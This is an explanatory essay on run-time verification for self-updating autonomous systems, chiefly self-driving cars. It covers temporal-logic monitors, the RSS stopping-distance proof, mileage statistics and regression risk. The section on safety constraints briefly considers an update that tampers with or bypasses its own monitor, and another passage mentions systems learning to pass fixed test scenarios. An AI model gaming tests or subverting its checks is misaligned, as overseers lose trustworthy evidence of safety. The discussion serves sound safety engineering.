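# Run-time verification of safety properties in self-evolving autonomous systems

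## What self-evolving systems are and what run-time verification checks

Run-time verification checks a system's execution, as it happens, against a precisely stated property. Self-evolving systems are machines and programs that change their own software, learned model or structure while in service, including in ways their designers did not list beforehand. Run-time verification matters for these systems because engineers gather most of their evidence that a car or a robot is safe before it goes into service, and that evidence describes a version that may no longer exist once the system has changed itself. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a paper on software agents that revise their own policies, identifies the hard question as whether each added capability preserves the safety of the one before it.

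### Adapting, updating and evolving

A system can be autonomous without changing. For example, a car may steer and brake without a driver for years on the same program. Self-adaptive systems adjust their behaviour or configuration while they run, but they choose among responses that their designers foresaw. A car that relies more on radar in fog because an engineer wrote that rule is self-adaptive. A system does not change itself when engineers write a new version and install it.

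In *The vision of self-evolving computing systems*, Weyns and colleagues distinguish self-evolution from self-adaptation using the operational domain, the conditions in which a system ought to meet its goals. In driving, the operational design domain is the set of road, weather, speed and traffic conditions for which engineers designed and checked the system. Self-adaptation handles change within the domain, whereas self-evolution changes the domain's limits, a task still done largely by human developers.

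Their design starts from a self-adaptive system and adds a detector for changes the system cannot handle, along with an "evolutionary engine". The engine holds a model of the system's architecture, goals and surroundings. When the detector fires, or an operator adds a new goal, the engine tries out variants of that model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a failure does no harm. It scores each variant and replaces the running architecture with one that meets the goals. It can also fetch ready-made components from "computing warehouses", catalogues that give each component a machine-readable data sheet and installation instructions. In one of their examples, dirty lenses spoil the pictures from a city's traffic cameras. The engine finds a noise-removal module in the warehouse, experiments with architectures that include it, and installs the result. People still write the components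 and may set limits on what the system does, but they don't have to decide how the components fit together.

Weyns and colleagues present this as a proposal. The camera example also shows how the safety problem arises. The engine judges its candidates by image resolution and quality, and neither measure would reveal that the new module delays a collision warning by half a second. Weyns and colleagues list evaluation functions "with guarantees" among the things still to be invented.

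A working sandbox of this kind exists for pure software. *MOSS* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own source code. After building a candidate version, the system starts several short-lived containers, isolated from the live one, and reruns the tasks that exposed the original fault. It runs each task several times to catch intermittent failures. Reviewing the code would not be enough, because some faults, such as races between two processes, appear only when the code runs. Testing a car this way is harder. The system can replay a text prompt exactly, but the other vehicles in a recording of motorway traffic do not react when the new software brakes earlier than the old.

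Researchers disagree about how much of a system must change before it counts as "self-evolving". Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, reserve the term for changes to the system that produces the behaviour, such as its memory organisation, its model architecture or even its body. They class adjusting the parameters of a given model as mere adaptation, and they know of no system that evolves in all the ways they describe. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, use a looser definition, which requires only that an update comes from the machine's own experience, lasts, and involves some initiative by the machine. The looser definition is better for safety purposes because a changed weight in a neural network can reverse a braking decision just as a changed line of code can.

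### The feedback loop, short and long

Adaptation and evolution both use a feedback loop, which engineers usually divide into monitor, analyse, plan and execute stages. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) treats this loop as the basic framework for self-adaptation in robots. In a car, the monitor stage collects measurements such as speed, distance to other vehicles and the health of the sensors. The analyse stage looks for mismatches between these measurements and the car's goals. The plan stage selects a change, perhaps a lower speed or a different way of estimating distance, and the execute stage applies it. All four stages draw on a shared knowledge base of models and past measurements. A recent variant called MAPLE-K adds a step that verifies whether an adaptation is legitimate. The loop's "monitor" stage only gathers data, whereas a monitor in run-time verification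 checks data against a specified property.

Mallozzi (2018), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, places one such loop inside another. In the short loop, a single machine adapts while it operates. In the long loop, developers use field data from many machines to build new versions, which they send back to the machines. A short-loop change affects only one vehicle, but it may take effect within a second, leaving almost no time for a check. The long loop leaves time for testing, but any mistake that testing misses reaches every vehicle at once. How far the long loop counts as self-evolution depends on how much of the work engineers still do. For any one car, though, the distinction makes little difference, because its software changes either way.

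Nguyen and colleagues also separate timescales, but within one robot. The robot's policy, perception and memory stay fixed during a control loop that runs over milliseconds to seconds, and change only in a slower loop that runs over hours to months. This assumption makes it easier to check a version before it acts, but not every design satisfies it.

### A driving model that updates itself

*EvoPSF* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving model that can adjust its own weights between sensor frames. The underlying model, SparseDrive, detects the objects around the car, predicts where they will go and proposes several paths for the car, each with a probability. An update starts when the planner is too unsure which path to take, as measured by the entropy H = −Σ s log s, where s is the probability of each path. Entropy is zero if one path has all the probability and grows as the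 probabilities even out. The threshold is 1.7779, which in natural logarithms is about the entropy of six equally likely paths.

Above that threshold, the system selects the 35 objects to which the planner gives the most attention. It compares each object's predicted position with the position detected one frame later, ignoring detections with a confidence of 0.5 or lower. It then sums the errors and takes one very small gradient descent step, which changes the model's weights to reduce the total. The architecture, the thresholds and the update rule stay as the designers set them.

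The tests used nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. Jin and colleagues compared the fixed model with EvoPSF and with a simpler self-updating method that only pushes the planner towards greater certainty. The figures are collision rates of the planned paths, in per cent.

| Test | Fixed model | EvoPSF | Pushing for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
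| Standard nuScenes | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Added rain | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.156 |
| Added fog | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| Added snow | 1.084 | 1.070 | 1.139 |

EvoPSF improves on the fixed model in every row, mostly by a little. The last column is at least as important, because it shows that a plausible method of self-improvement made the driving worse in all six tests. Jin and colleagues also found that removing the confidence filter, so that the model learned from doubtful detections too, roughly tripled the collision rate in that experiment, from 0.177 to 0.548 per cent.

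None of this guarantees safety. The evidence is averages over recorded drives, and no plan moved a real car. The algorithm updates the weights and uses them to plan the next path without testing them first. The confidence filter screens what the model learns from, but it relies on the perception module's own confidence, which can be high even when the module is wrong in unfamiliar weather.

The research only partly answers whether cars on public roads already do anything like this. Jin and colleagues report that developers still train most autonomous-driving models offline and give them no means of adjusting to new conditions. Nguyen and colleagues find much the same in humanoid robots, whose developers typically train a policy, freeze it and deploy it. Zavala (2021), in *Adaptive monitoring for autonomous vehicles using the HAFLoop architecture*, put run-time learning into real vehicles,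 but the software learned how best to monitor, not how to drive. On this evidence, a car in service changes mainly through the long loop, and individual learning is limited to experiments. But these works cover research systems rather than manufacturers' fleets, so what a given production car learns for itself between updates is still an open question.

### One car behind another

For example, suppose a car is following another along a motorway. Its sensors measure the gap and the speeds of both cars, a learned model predicts what the car ahead will do, and a planner decides whether to accelerate, hold or brake. The car ahead may brake hard at any moment. Meanwhile, the follower's software changes. The prediction model may adjust its weights in the short loop after a run of poor predictions, much as in EvoPSF, or a new version built from the whole fleet's recordings may take over partway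 through the drive. The passengers would probably notice neither. Whichever change occurs, the follower must still keep enough distance to stop without hitting the car ahead, however hard that car brakes.

Checking this at run time requires a trace, which is a recorded sequence of a running system's events or states. Every tenth of a second, the car might record the gap, the speeds and the software version in control. Engineers then write the requirement as a formula, often in linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences. Its main operators are G ("at every step"), F ("at some step"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). If *enough* stands for "the gap is at least the required distance", the requirement is G *enough*.

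The monitor is the component that reads the trace and gives a verdict. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, make two demands of a good one. It must not commit itself while some continuation of the trace could still lead to a different answer, and it must commit itself as soon as every continuation leads to the same answer. Two truth values cannot meet the first demand, since early in a drive the record supports neither "true" nor "false". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three. With u for the trace so far and φ for the property, the verdict is

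- satisfied, if φ holds on every infinite continuation of u;
- violated, if φ fails on every infinite continuation of u;
- not yet decided, in all other cases.

The monitor checks the following trace of five events from the motorway against two rules. The car must always keep enough distance, and the new software version must not control the car until it has passed its check.

| Event | What the car records | Enough distance, always | No driving before the check |
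|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough distance; old version drives | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 2 | Enough distance; old version drives | not yet decided | not yet decided |
| 3 | Enough distance; new version passes its check | not yet decided | satisfied |
| 4 | Enough distance; new version drives | not yet decided | satisfied |
| 5 | Too little distance; new version drives | violated | satisfied |

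After four good events, the distance rule is no closer to being confirmed than it was after one, because the car could still get too close at the next step. One bad event violates the rule permanently. Even if the car drops back at event 6, it has broken a rule that said "always". This is typical of a safety property, which is a property whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone. Such a property can be confirmed only if the danger it names can expire, as in the last column, where the new version can no longer drive unchecked once it has passed its check. A time limit has the same effect. "Enough distance for the next ten minutes" can be confirmed, but only after the ten minutes have passed, when the verdict is useful only as a record.

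The last two columns also differ at event 5. The new version passed its check and nobody broke the rule about checking, but the car is too close.

### How a formula becomes a monitor

A monitor can be a finite automaton, a small machine that moves between a handful of states as events arrive, so it does not have to store the whole drive. Bauer and colleagues work through a rule of the same form as the one about the check, that a program must not start any parallel thread before it has finished initialising. Their monitor has three states. It begins in "not yet decided", moves to "satisfied" if initialisation comes first or to "violated" if a thread does, and then stays there. The distance rule needs only two states, because no event can lead to "satisfied".

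For any formula φ, the construction builds two automata, one that accepts the infinite sequences satisfying φ and one that accepts those violating it. In each automaton, the procedure marks the states from which an accepted sequence is still possible. The monitor then feeds every event to both. When the automaton for φ can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can satisfy φ, and the verdict is "violated". When the automaton for the negation can no longer be in one, the verdict is "satisfied". In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but this seems not to be prohibitive in practice. Bauer and colleagues ran their generator on 97 formulae from a standard collection of specification patterns, and wherever a verdict was possible, the monitor had about as many states as the formula had symbols.

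That proviso excluded 43 of the 97 formulae, for which the monitor consisted of a single state that always gives "not yet decided". The usual cause is a requirement without a deadline. A monitor can never find "Every request to brake eventually leads to braking" violated, because the brakes might still engage at the next step. If the requirement instead specifies braking within half a second, it is a safety property, and a monitor can catch the first breach. Requirements written for run-time verification therefore need numerical limits.

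The choice of property also decides whether a verdict comes in time to help. "Never touch the car ahead" is a valid safety property, but a monitor for it would be useless for preventing a crash because it would detect the violation only on impact. A monitor for the stopping-distance rule raises the alarm earlier, while braking may still prevent a crash. As Leucker and Schallhart point out, run-time verification itself only detects violations. Designers have to supply another component to respond to them.

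### How this differs from model checking and testing

Model checking examines every execution that a model of the system allows, before the system runs. If it succeeds, the result covers all those executions, and it can return "satisfied" for a property such as G *enough*, which a monitor never can. However, it requires an accurate model, and the number of states can grow too large for any computer to explore. Run-time verification checks only whether one observed trace obeys the property, which is far easier. For nondeterministic finite automata, deciding whether an automaton accepts a given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, whereas deciding whether one automaton's sequences all belong to another's is PSPACE-complete. A monitor also works on a black box, with no model of its insides. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* acknowledges that monitoring covers less than model checking, since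 a monitor checks only the executions that occur and cannot show how the system would behave in an emergency that has not happened.

Testing is closer to run-time verification, but a tester chooses inputs in advance and compares the system's outputs with the expected ones, while a monitor works with whatever inputs arise on the road. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitors left in the finished product as "testing forever". They also expected such monitors to become a major technique for adaptive systems, whose behaviour is hard to analyse in advance because it depends on the surroundings and changes over time. A monitor that runs on the same processor as the system can disturb the system's timing, and where timing is critical, the only simple remedy they see is separate monitoring hardware.

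The car's distance monitor on the motorway works without information about the prediction model, so it can keep checking the trace after that model has changed. (The requirements may change as well, and *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* covers that case.) But the entries in the trace have to keep their meaning. EvoPSF's updates are meant to improve prediction, yet in Jin and colleagues' tests the object detection scores also changed. If the monitor measures the gap using a network that has just updated itself, it may keep reporting "enough distance" when the gap has become too small.

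## Why an earlier check may not hold after a change

An update can undermine proofs, simulations and road tests as well as monitors. The argument for this is short:

1. A check supports a claim about one version of a system, under stated assumptions, in a stated operational design domain.
2. A change alters at least one of these.
3. So the claim needs a new argument before anyone can make it about the changed system.

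Suppose engineers drive a car with version 12 of its software for a year in dry weather. Anything they conclude from this about version 13, or about version 12 in rain, depends on assuming that the difference does not matter. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier research that treats both cases as one problem, a system in a "new" situation. Either a new system has replaced an old one in the same surroundings, or the same system has moved to new surroundings.

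Any edit produces a new version and so satisfies the second premise. Even a small edit therefore needs a new argument, though it may be only one line long. For example, to conclude that rewording a message on the passengers' screen doesn't lengthen the car's stopping distance, somebody has to know that the screen software cannot delay the braking software, such as by competing for the same processor.

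Even when an earlier check may no longer hold, the changed system may still be safe and the old evidence may still have some value. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, write that learning or a new environment may have "weakened or invalidated" the original verification. They want the system to determine how far this has happened and, for example, to warn its users that it has become less reliable. To do so, the system would need a record of what its verification depends on.

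After a car's software changes, it can be hard to find a new argument that the car is safe. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) notes that over-the-air updates can modify a vehicle's critical software, contrary to standard engineering practice, and that no rigorous validation technique exists for cars that rely on end-to-end machine learning.

### How an update can make a safe gap unsafe

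The motorway example shows how evidence lapses even when it takes the form of a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define how far a car must stay behind another. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. In the worst case it considers, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. Then it brakes until it stops. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is

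d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

where

- v and w are the speeds of the follower and the car ahead;
- ρ is the follower's response time;
- a is the follower's greatest acceleration during the response;
- b is the braking the follower can guarantee;
- B is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead.

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

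The proof that a careful follower never hits the car ahead is by induction. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d, and the follower starts in one that is not dangerous. If the gap later shrinks to d, the follower responds within ρ and brakes, and by the definition of d it can stop in time. Either the gap becomes safe again or the follower stops, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous situation.

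Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required distance is about 39.1 metres, so a follower 45 metres behind has almost 6 metres to spare. In the table, one quantity changes at a time.

| What has changed | Required distance | Is 45 m enough? |
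|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1 m | yes |
| The version: an update slows the response to 0.8 s | 51.6 m | no |
| The domain: in rain, the follower can guarantee only 5 m/s² of braking | 55.1 m | no |
| An assumption: the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | no |

The slower response could come from a larger prediction network that takes longer to run, or from software that waits for three more camera frames, at ten frames a second, before it classifies the car ahead as braking. Either change might well make the predictions more accurate. But the follower becomes unsafe once its response takes longer than about 0.64 seconds, even though neither car's speed or position has changed.

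In the worst case, the car ahead would have stopped and the follower would hit it at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). A crash is not certain, because the car ahead may not brake, and 42.8 metres would be enough if the follower held its speed during the response instead of accelerating. But after the update, the follower is no longer guaranteed to be able to stop in time regardless of what the car ahead does.

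The proof is correct, but its induction assumes that a car enters the dangerous region at its edge, when the gap has only just become too small. The update moves the edge past the car, leaving it 6.6 metres inside the region, where even a prompt response may come too late. A monitor with 39.1 metres written into its rule would not detect this, which is one reason to monitor a design's assumptions at run time as well as the gap.

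A proof can make such changes easier to handle if it treats the quantities that may change as parameters. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the same model, does this for reaction time. After an update, engineers need a trustworthy upper limit on the new response time and a larger gap, but not a new theorem. The limits on other drivers are harder to settle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the follower cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. They want regulators to set reasonable values, because assuming unlimited braking would mean treating every car in front as stationary, and traffic would barely move.

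### Do small changes have small effects?

Engineers often change a system a little at a time, and for some quantities a small change does little harm. With the speeds and limits above, the required distance is about 18.8 + 40ρ + 1.3ρ² metres, so every extra tenth of a second of response time adds roughly 4 metres. Someone who knows the formula and can measure the response time can calculate how much distance a small delay adds.

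Even a small slowdown can make a system unsafe. At 45 metres, a response time of 0.64 seconds is safe and one of 0.65 is not. Small changes also add up. Suppose each update slows the response by 0.02 seconds, which adds about 0.8 metres to the required distance. An engineer who compares each version only with the one before it will find nothing alarming, but the eighth update takes the response time to 0.66 seconds and the required distance to 45.7 metres. Comparing each version with the one that engineers originally verified would reveal the problem.

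The size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Replacing "less than" with "greater than" in a program changes one character and may make a car brake exactly when it should not. Learned models can also change behaviour abruptly when they choose between options. If a planner picks the action with the higher score, and braking scores 0.41 while holding speed scores 0.40, a weight update that shifts each score by 0.01 can reverse the order, so the car holds its speed where it used to brake. A small edit therefore leaves an earlier check valid only if someone can show that the checked behaviour varies smoothly with what was edited, and by how much. Few updates come with such a demonstration, and providing one would itself mean making a new argument that the system is still safe.

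Simulation does not remove the problem, because a simulator's accuracy may depend on which version of the system it simulates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then replace that policy with one that, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to this behavior, because the old policy never produced it, so its accuracy with the old policy gives no assurance about the new one.

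### What a clean driving record can establish

Test mileage is the most familiar evidence for a self-driving car's safety, and it is especially sensitive to change. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in each mile, independently of the other miles. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n miles without a failure, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

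In their RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of this calculation to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

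That is the most favourable case. The distances grow if some failures occur and the aim is to show that the cars are 20 per cent better than human drivers. The following figures are for 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Kind of event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a 20 per cent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 11 billion |
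| Reported injuries | 77 | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 65 million |

These figures treat the human rate as known exactly. Comparing a new version of the software with the old one would take still more miles, because both rates are estimates. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying changes in performance would take many millions of miles, and more as the cars improved, because safer cars have fewer failures to count.

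Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a stricter target, a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, and estimate that showing a system meets it would take 30 billion miles of driving. They argue that this testing must start again if a single line of the planning software changes. Their argument holds when mileage is the only evidence, but not in general, because engineers can sometimes show that a changed line has no effect on driving.

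The statistics assume that the car and its use stay the same throughout. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two further assumptions behind failure-free testing, that the testers recognise every failure and that the test cases resemble real operation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally false, but defends the calculation because it gives the best possible case. If a company cannot support its claim even by assuming that nothing changed, the claim is too optimistic.

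Regular updates make the problem worse. The hundred cars in Kalra and Paddock's example would cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If they received new software every month and only the current version's miles counted, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. For a car that adjusts its weights between sensor frames, as in the EvoPSF experiments, a version may last only a few metres of road, so counting its miles is pointless.

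### Borrowing evidence from an earlier version

Miles driven with version 12 of a program count as evidence about version 13 only to the extent that there is reason to think the versions are alike or the new one is better. Starting from zero seems wasteful, since the two versions are related. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, point out that labels such as "proven in use" depend on this kind of reasoning, because the successful operation they refer to often concerns a different, though related, system or environment.

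In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues develop a conservative Bayesian method for using an older system's failure history when assessing its replacement. In Bayesian methods, assessors start with a degree of confidence and revise it as evidence arrives. Ordinary versions require a complete set of starting beliefs, which assessors rarely have. In the conservative version, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable complete set consistent with them. In *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability*, Salako and colleagues derive the lowest confidence in system B that can result when systems A and B have both run without failure and there is evidence that B is at least as reliable as A.

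Evidence about an old version supports a new one only as far as assessors are confident that the new one is no worse. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that the old version meets a safety target and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. Before the new version has driven at all, they can guarantee only 85 per cent confidence that it meets the target, because in the worst case the 5 per cent and 10 per cent doubts add up. If the old version drives another billion miles without failure, confidence in it approaches 100 per cent, but the guaranteed figure for the new version cannot rise above 90. Only better evidence about the change, or miles driven by the new version, can raise it further.

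Strigini argues that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that the limited flying done before a commercial aircraft was certified added almost nothing to the support for a claim of fewer than one accident in a billion hours. Strigini considers this Bayesian approach more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because every company takes many precautions before a car's first test drive. The safety argument then has to rest mostly on those precautions, which an update may also affect.

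### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest relevant record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Although this mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

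Waymo's analysis pools miles driven under different software and hardware releases. The company says that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers who study features such as automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' products. It also says that recent releases account for a larger share of the miles because the fleet has grown.

Those reasons justify pooling to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but they do not make the result informative about the newest release. If the release responsible for the last 10 million miles had twice the average rate of injury crashes, the reported reduction would fall only from 82.1 to about 81.5 per cent. A bad release would be almost impossible to detect from rarer harms. The published figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries in the entire record, against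 58 for human drivers, so a typical release would have none whether it was better or worse than its predecessor.

Waymo treats the safety of new releases as a separate question. It assesses every candidate before release and presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. In Waymo's view, the crash record helps to confirm that this approval process works. Using the old miles to judge the process is better than applying them directly to a new version, since the process may stay the same while the software changes. But the number of releases then matters as well as the number of miles. By the rule of three, if a process had approved 30 releases and all had turned out well, up to a tenth of the releases it approves could still be bad. The record also supports only changes that go through the process, so it would not be evidence that a car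 that rewrote its own planner during a drive was safe.

Location matters too. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports an analysis by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The table lists the IIHS results next to Waymo's own figures for injury crashes.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, same measure | Difference, Waymo's analysis | Difference in crash rate, IIHS |
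|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |

Of the three cities, San Francisco shows the largest improvement in one analysis and the smallest in the other. The analyses presumably count different crashes or use different human benchmarks. In Waymo's data, most of the variation between cities comes from the human drivers, whose crash rate more than triples from Phoenix to San Francisco. Estimates of how much safer the system is than a human therefore depend on the city and the analysis, even before the software changes.

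For the car on the motorway, this record is of little use. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles, and its cities have little snow. The overall average also hides differences between kinds of crash. Injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, the kind most like the motorway example, were 48 per cent rarer than for human drivers, well short of the overall 82 per cent. (Waymo counts them regardless of which vehicle did the hitting.)

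### Updates that improve the average and lose old abilities

An update to a learned model can improve it overall but make it worse on cases it used to handle correctly. For example, a model might classify 950 of 1,000 traffic scenes correctly before an update and 960 after it. Its accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 per cent, but it may now misclassify some scenes that it previously got right.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
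|---|---|---|
| Right before (950 scenes) | 930 | 20 |
| Wrong before (50 scenes) | 30 | 20 |

The update has corrected 30 mistakes but introduced 20 in scenes that the old model handled correctly. Those 20 scenes are 2 per cent of all scenes and account for half of the new model's 40 errors. Software engineers call it a regression when something that used to work stops working. If the 20 scenes all show a lorry braking in low sun, the update may have made the car more dangerous despite the better score. Engineers may also have designed the rest of the car around the old model's known weaknesses, and those precautions may not cover the new ones.

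Regressions happen because a neural network stores its abilities in shared weights. Training on new examples adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those examples. The same weights also affect answers about older examples, which have no influence on the adjustment unless the training includes them. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. For example, a car that learned from a week of driving in fog could get worse at driving on clear nights, and the fog data would not reveal the decline.

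In Jin and colleagues' driving tests, adjusting the planner to be more certain raised the average collision rate. EvoPSF lowered the rate slightly, but its updates may still have caused new collisions in some scenes while preventing more in others. Only a scene-by-scene comparison would show whether this happened.

Such a comparison is an obvious precaution and is easy to make, since engineers can run both versions on the same recordings. It has the same statistical limit as mileage. If 3,000 representative scenes show no regression, then by the rule of three the regression rate could still be as high as one in a thousand scenes, and a car meets thousands of scenes on a long drive. Engineers weaken the evidence further if they keep adjusting an update until it passes the same scenes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn of this overfitting in tests built from fixed scenarios, where the system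 learns to pass the test and its results become a less reliable guide to how it will handle other situations.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Sampling leaves gaps, and there are limits to how far a program can fill them by inspecting each proposed update and deciding with certainty whether the result is safe. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program has it.

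No procedure can sort all car controllers into safe and unsafe. For any program P, we can build a controller that drives correctly while running P in the background, one step at a time, but accelerates into the car ahead if P ever finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P runs forever. A procedure that could sort all controllers would therefore also determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

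If a self-evolving system can install any program, no check can accept every safe update and reject every unsafe one. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. They can also use a cautious checker that approves an update only when it finds a proof that the update is safe. Such a checker never approves an unsafe update, provided that its rules are sound and its assumptions hold, but it will reject some harmless improvements.

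The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real car, because the car's computer has finite memory. A checker could in principle examine every state, but one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the practical obstacle is the amount of work. Restricting the permitted changes helps with both problems. EvoPSF changes only the weights of a network with a fixed structure, which performs a limited number of operations on each frame and then stops. Questions about the network's output for a given range of inputs are therefore decidable, though answering them for a large network may take far too long.

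Tighter restrictions on changes can make the check easy. On the motorway, designers could permit any change to the prediction model as long as the car still responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² while responding, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The original proof covers every version that meets these limits, including future ones, as long as the assumptions about the road and the car ahead hold. Someone still has to check that each version meets the limits. An update that needs 0.8 seconds to respond is not permitted, even if it predicts other drivers better and would be safe with a gap of 52 metres.

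## What verification would have to guarantee while a system changes

Limits on response time and braking make an update easier to check, but a car could still switch to a good new version at a dangerous moment, lose its brakes while the software loads, or install a version that tampers with its monitor. Verification would therefore have to enforce several safety constraints, conditions that every permitted change must keep true.

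This section combines six candidate guarantees drawn from statistics, medical software, nuclear power, machinery law and a formal model of driving. None of the sources lists all six.

1. When a new version takes over, the system is in that version's safe set, meaning the states from which the version can avoid a violation from then on. As a formula, x ∈ N, where x is the state at the moment of the change and N is the new version's safe set.
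2. Throughout the change, the system can still hand over to a fallback, a simpler and separately verified behaviour. So x ∈ F at every moment, where F is the fallback's safe set, and the fallback is ready to run.
3. The assumptions behind the safety evidence still hold: G (a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₙ), where each a is one assumption.
4. The system can detect a problem, decide what to do and react before it is too late: d + c + r < T, where d, c and r are the times for detection, decision and reaction, and T is the time left.
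5. A change cannot alter or bypass its own check. If C is the check, including its data and thresholds, then C is the same after the change as before, and no action reaches the brakes or steering without passing through it.
6. The risk of an unsafe change, summed over all changes, stays within a budget: p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … ≤ δ.

### What each constraint rules out

The update that slowed the follower's response to 0.8 seconds put the car, with a gap of 45 metres, outside the new version's safe set. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues depends on the car being inside that set. If the car had waited until the gap reached 52 metres before switching, the same update would have satisfied the constraint. A check of the software alone, without the traffic, cannot distinguish these two cases.

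A car can lose its fallback during an update even if the old and new software are both flawless. If the braking computer takes two seconds to restart, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 60 metres without being able to brake. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety rules for machinery, requires an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, except on hand-held machines and those where it would not reduce the risk. More broadly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide to changing licensed power plants, calls for changes to preserve "defense in depth", several successive layers of protection, partly because these also help against failures that nobody foresaw. Stopping is a good fallback for a saw but a poor one for a car in the fast lane of a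 motorway, so designers have to work out what F is before they can keep the car inside it.

Even if the software doesn't change, rain can invalidate an assumption by reducing the guaranteed braking of the following car. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants plant operators to monitor the effects of a change so that they can verify the assumptions used to justify it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a learning system adopt a change only after a statistical test shows an improvement. The method requires a new argument whenever the data distribution changes. Some assumptions are hard to monitor, however, such as the limit on how hard the car ahead can brake.

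On a motorway, a car following another at a gap of 45 metres has about 0.64 seconds before braking comes too late to rule out a collision. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, the decision 0.1 and the brakes 0.2, the total is 0.6 and the car is safe. An update that makes the car wait for one more camera frame raises the total to 0.7 seconds, which is too long. The machinery regulation applies the same reasoning to guards. If a person could reach a dangerous part before it stops moving, the guard must stay locked until the danger has passed, because stopping the machine when the guard opens would be too late.

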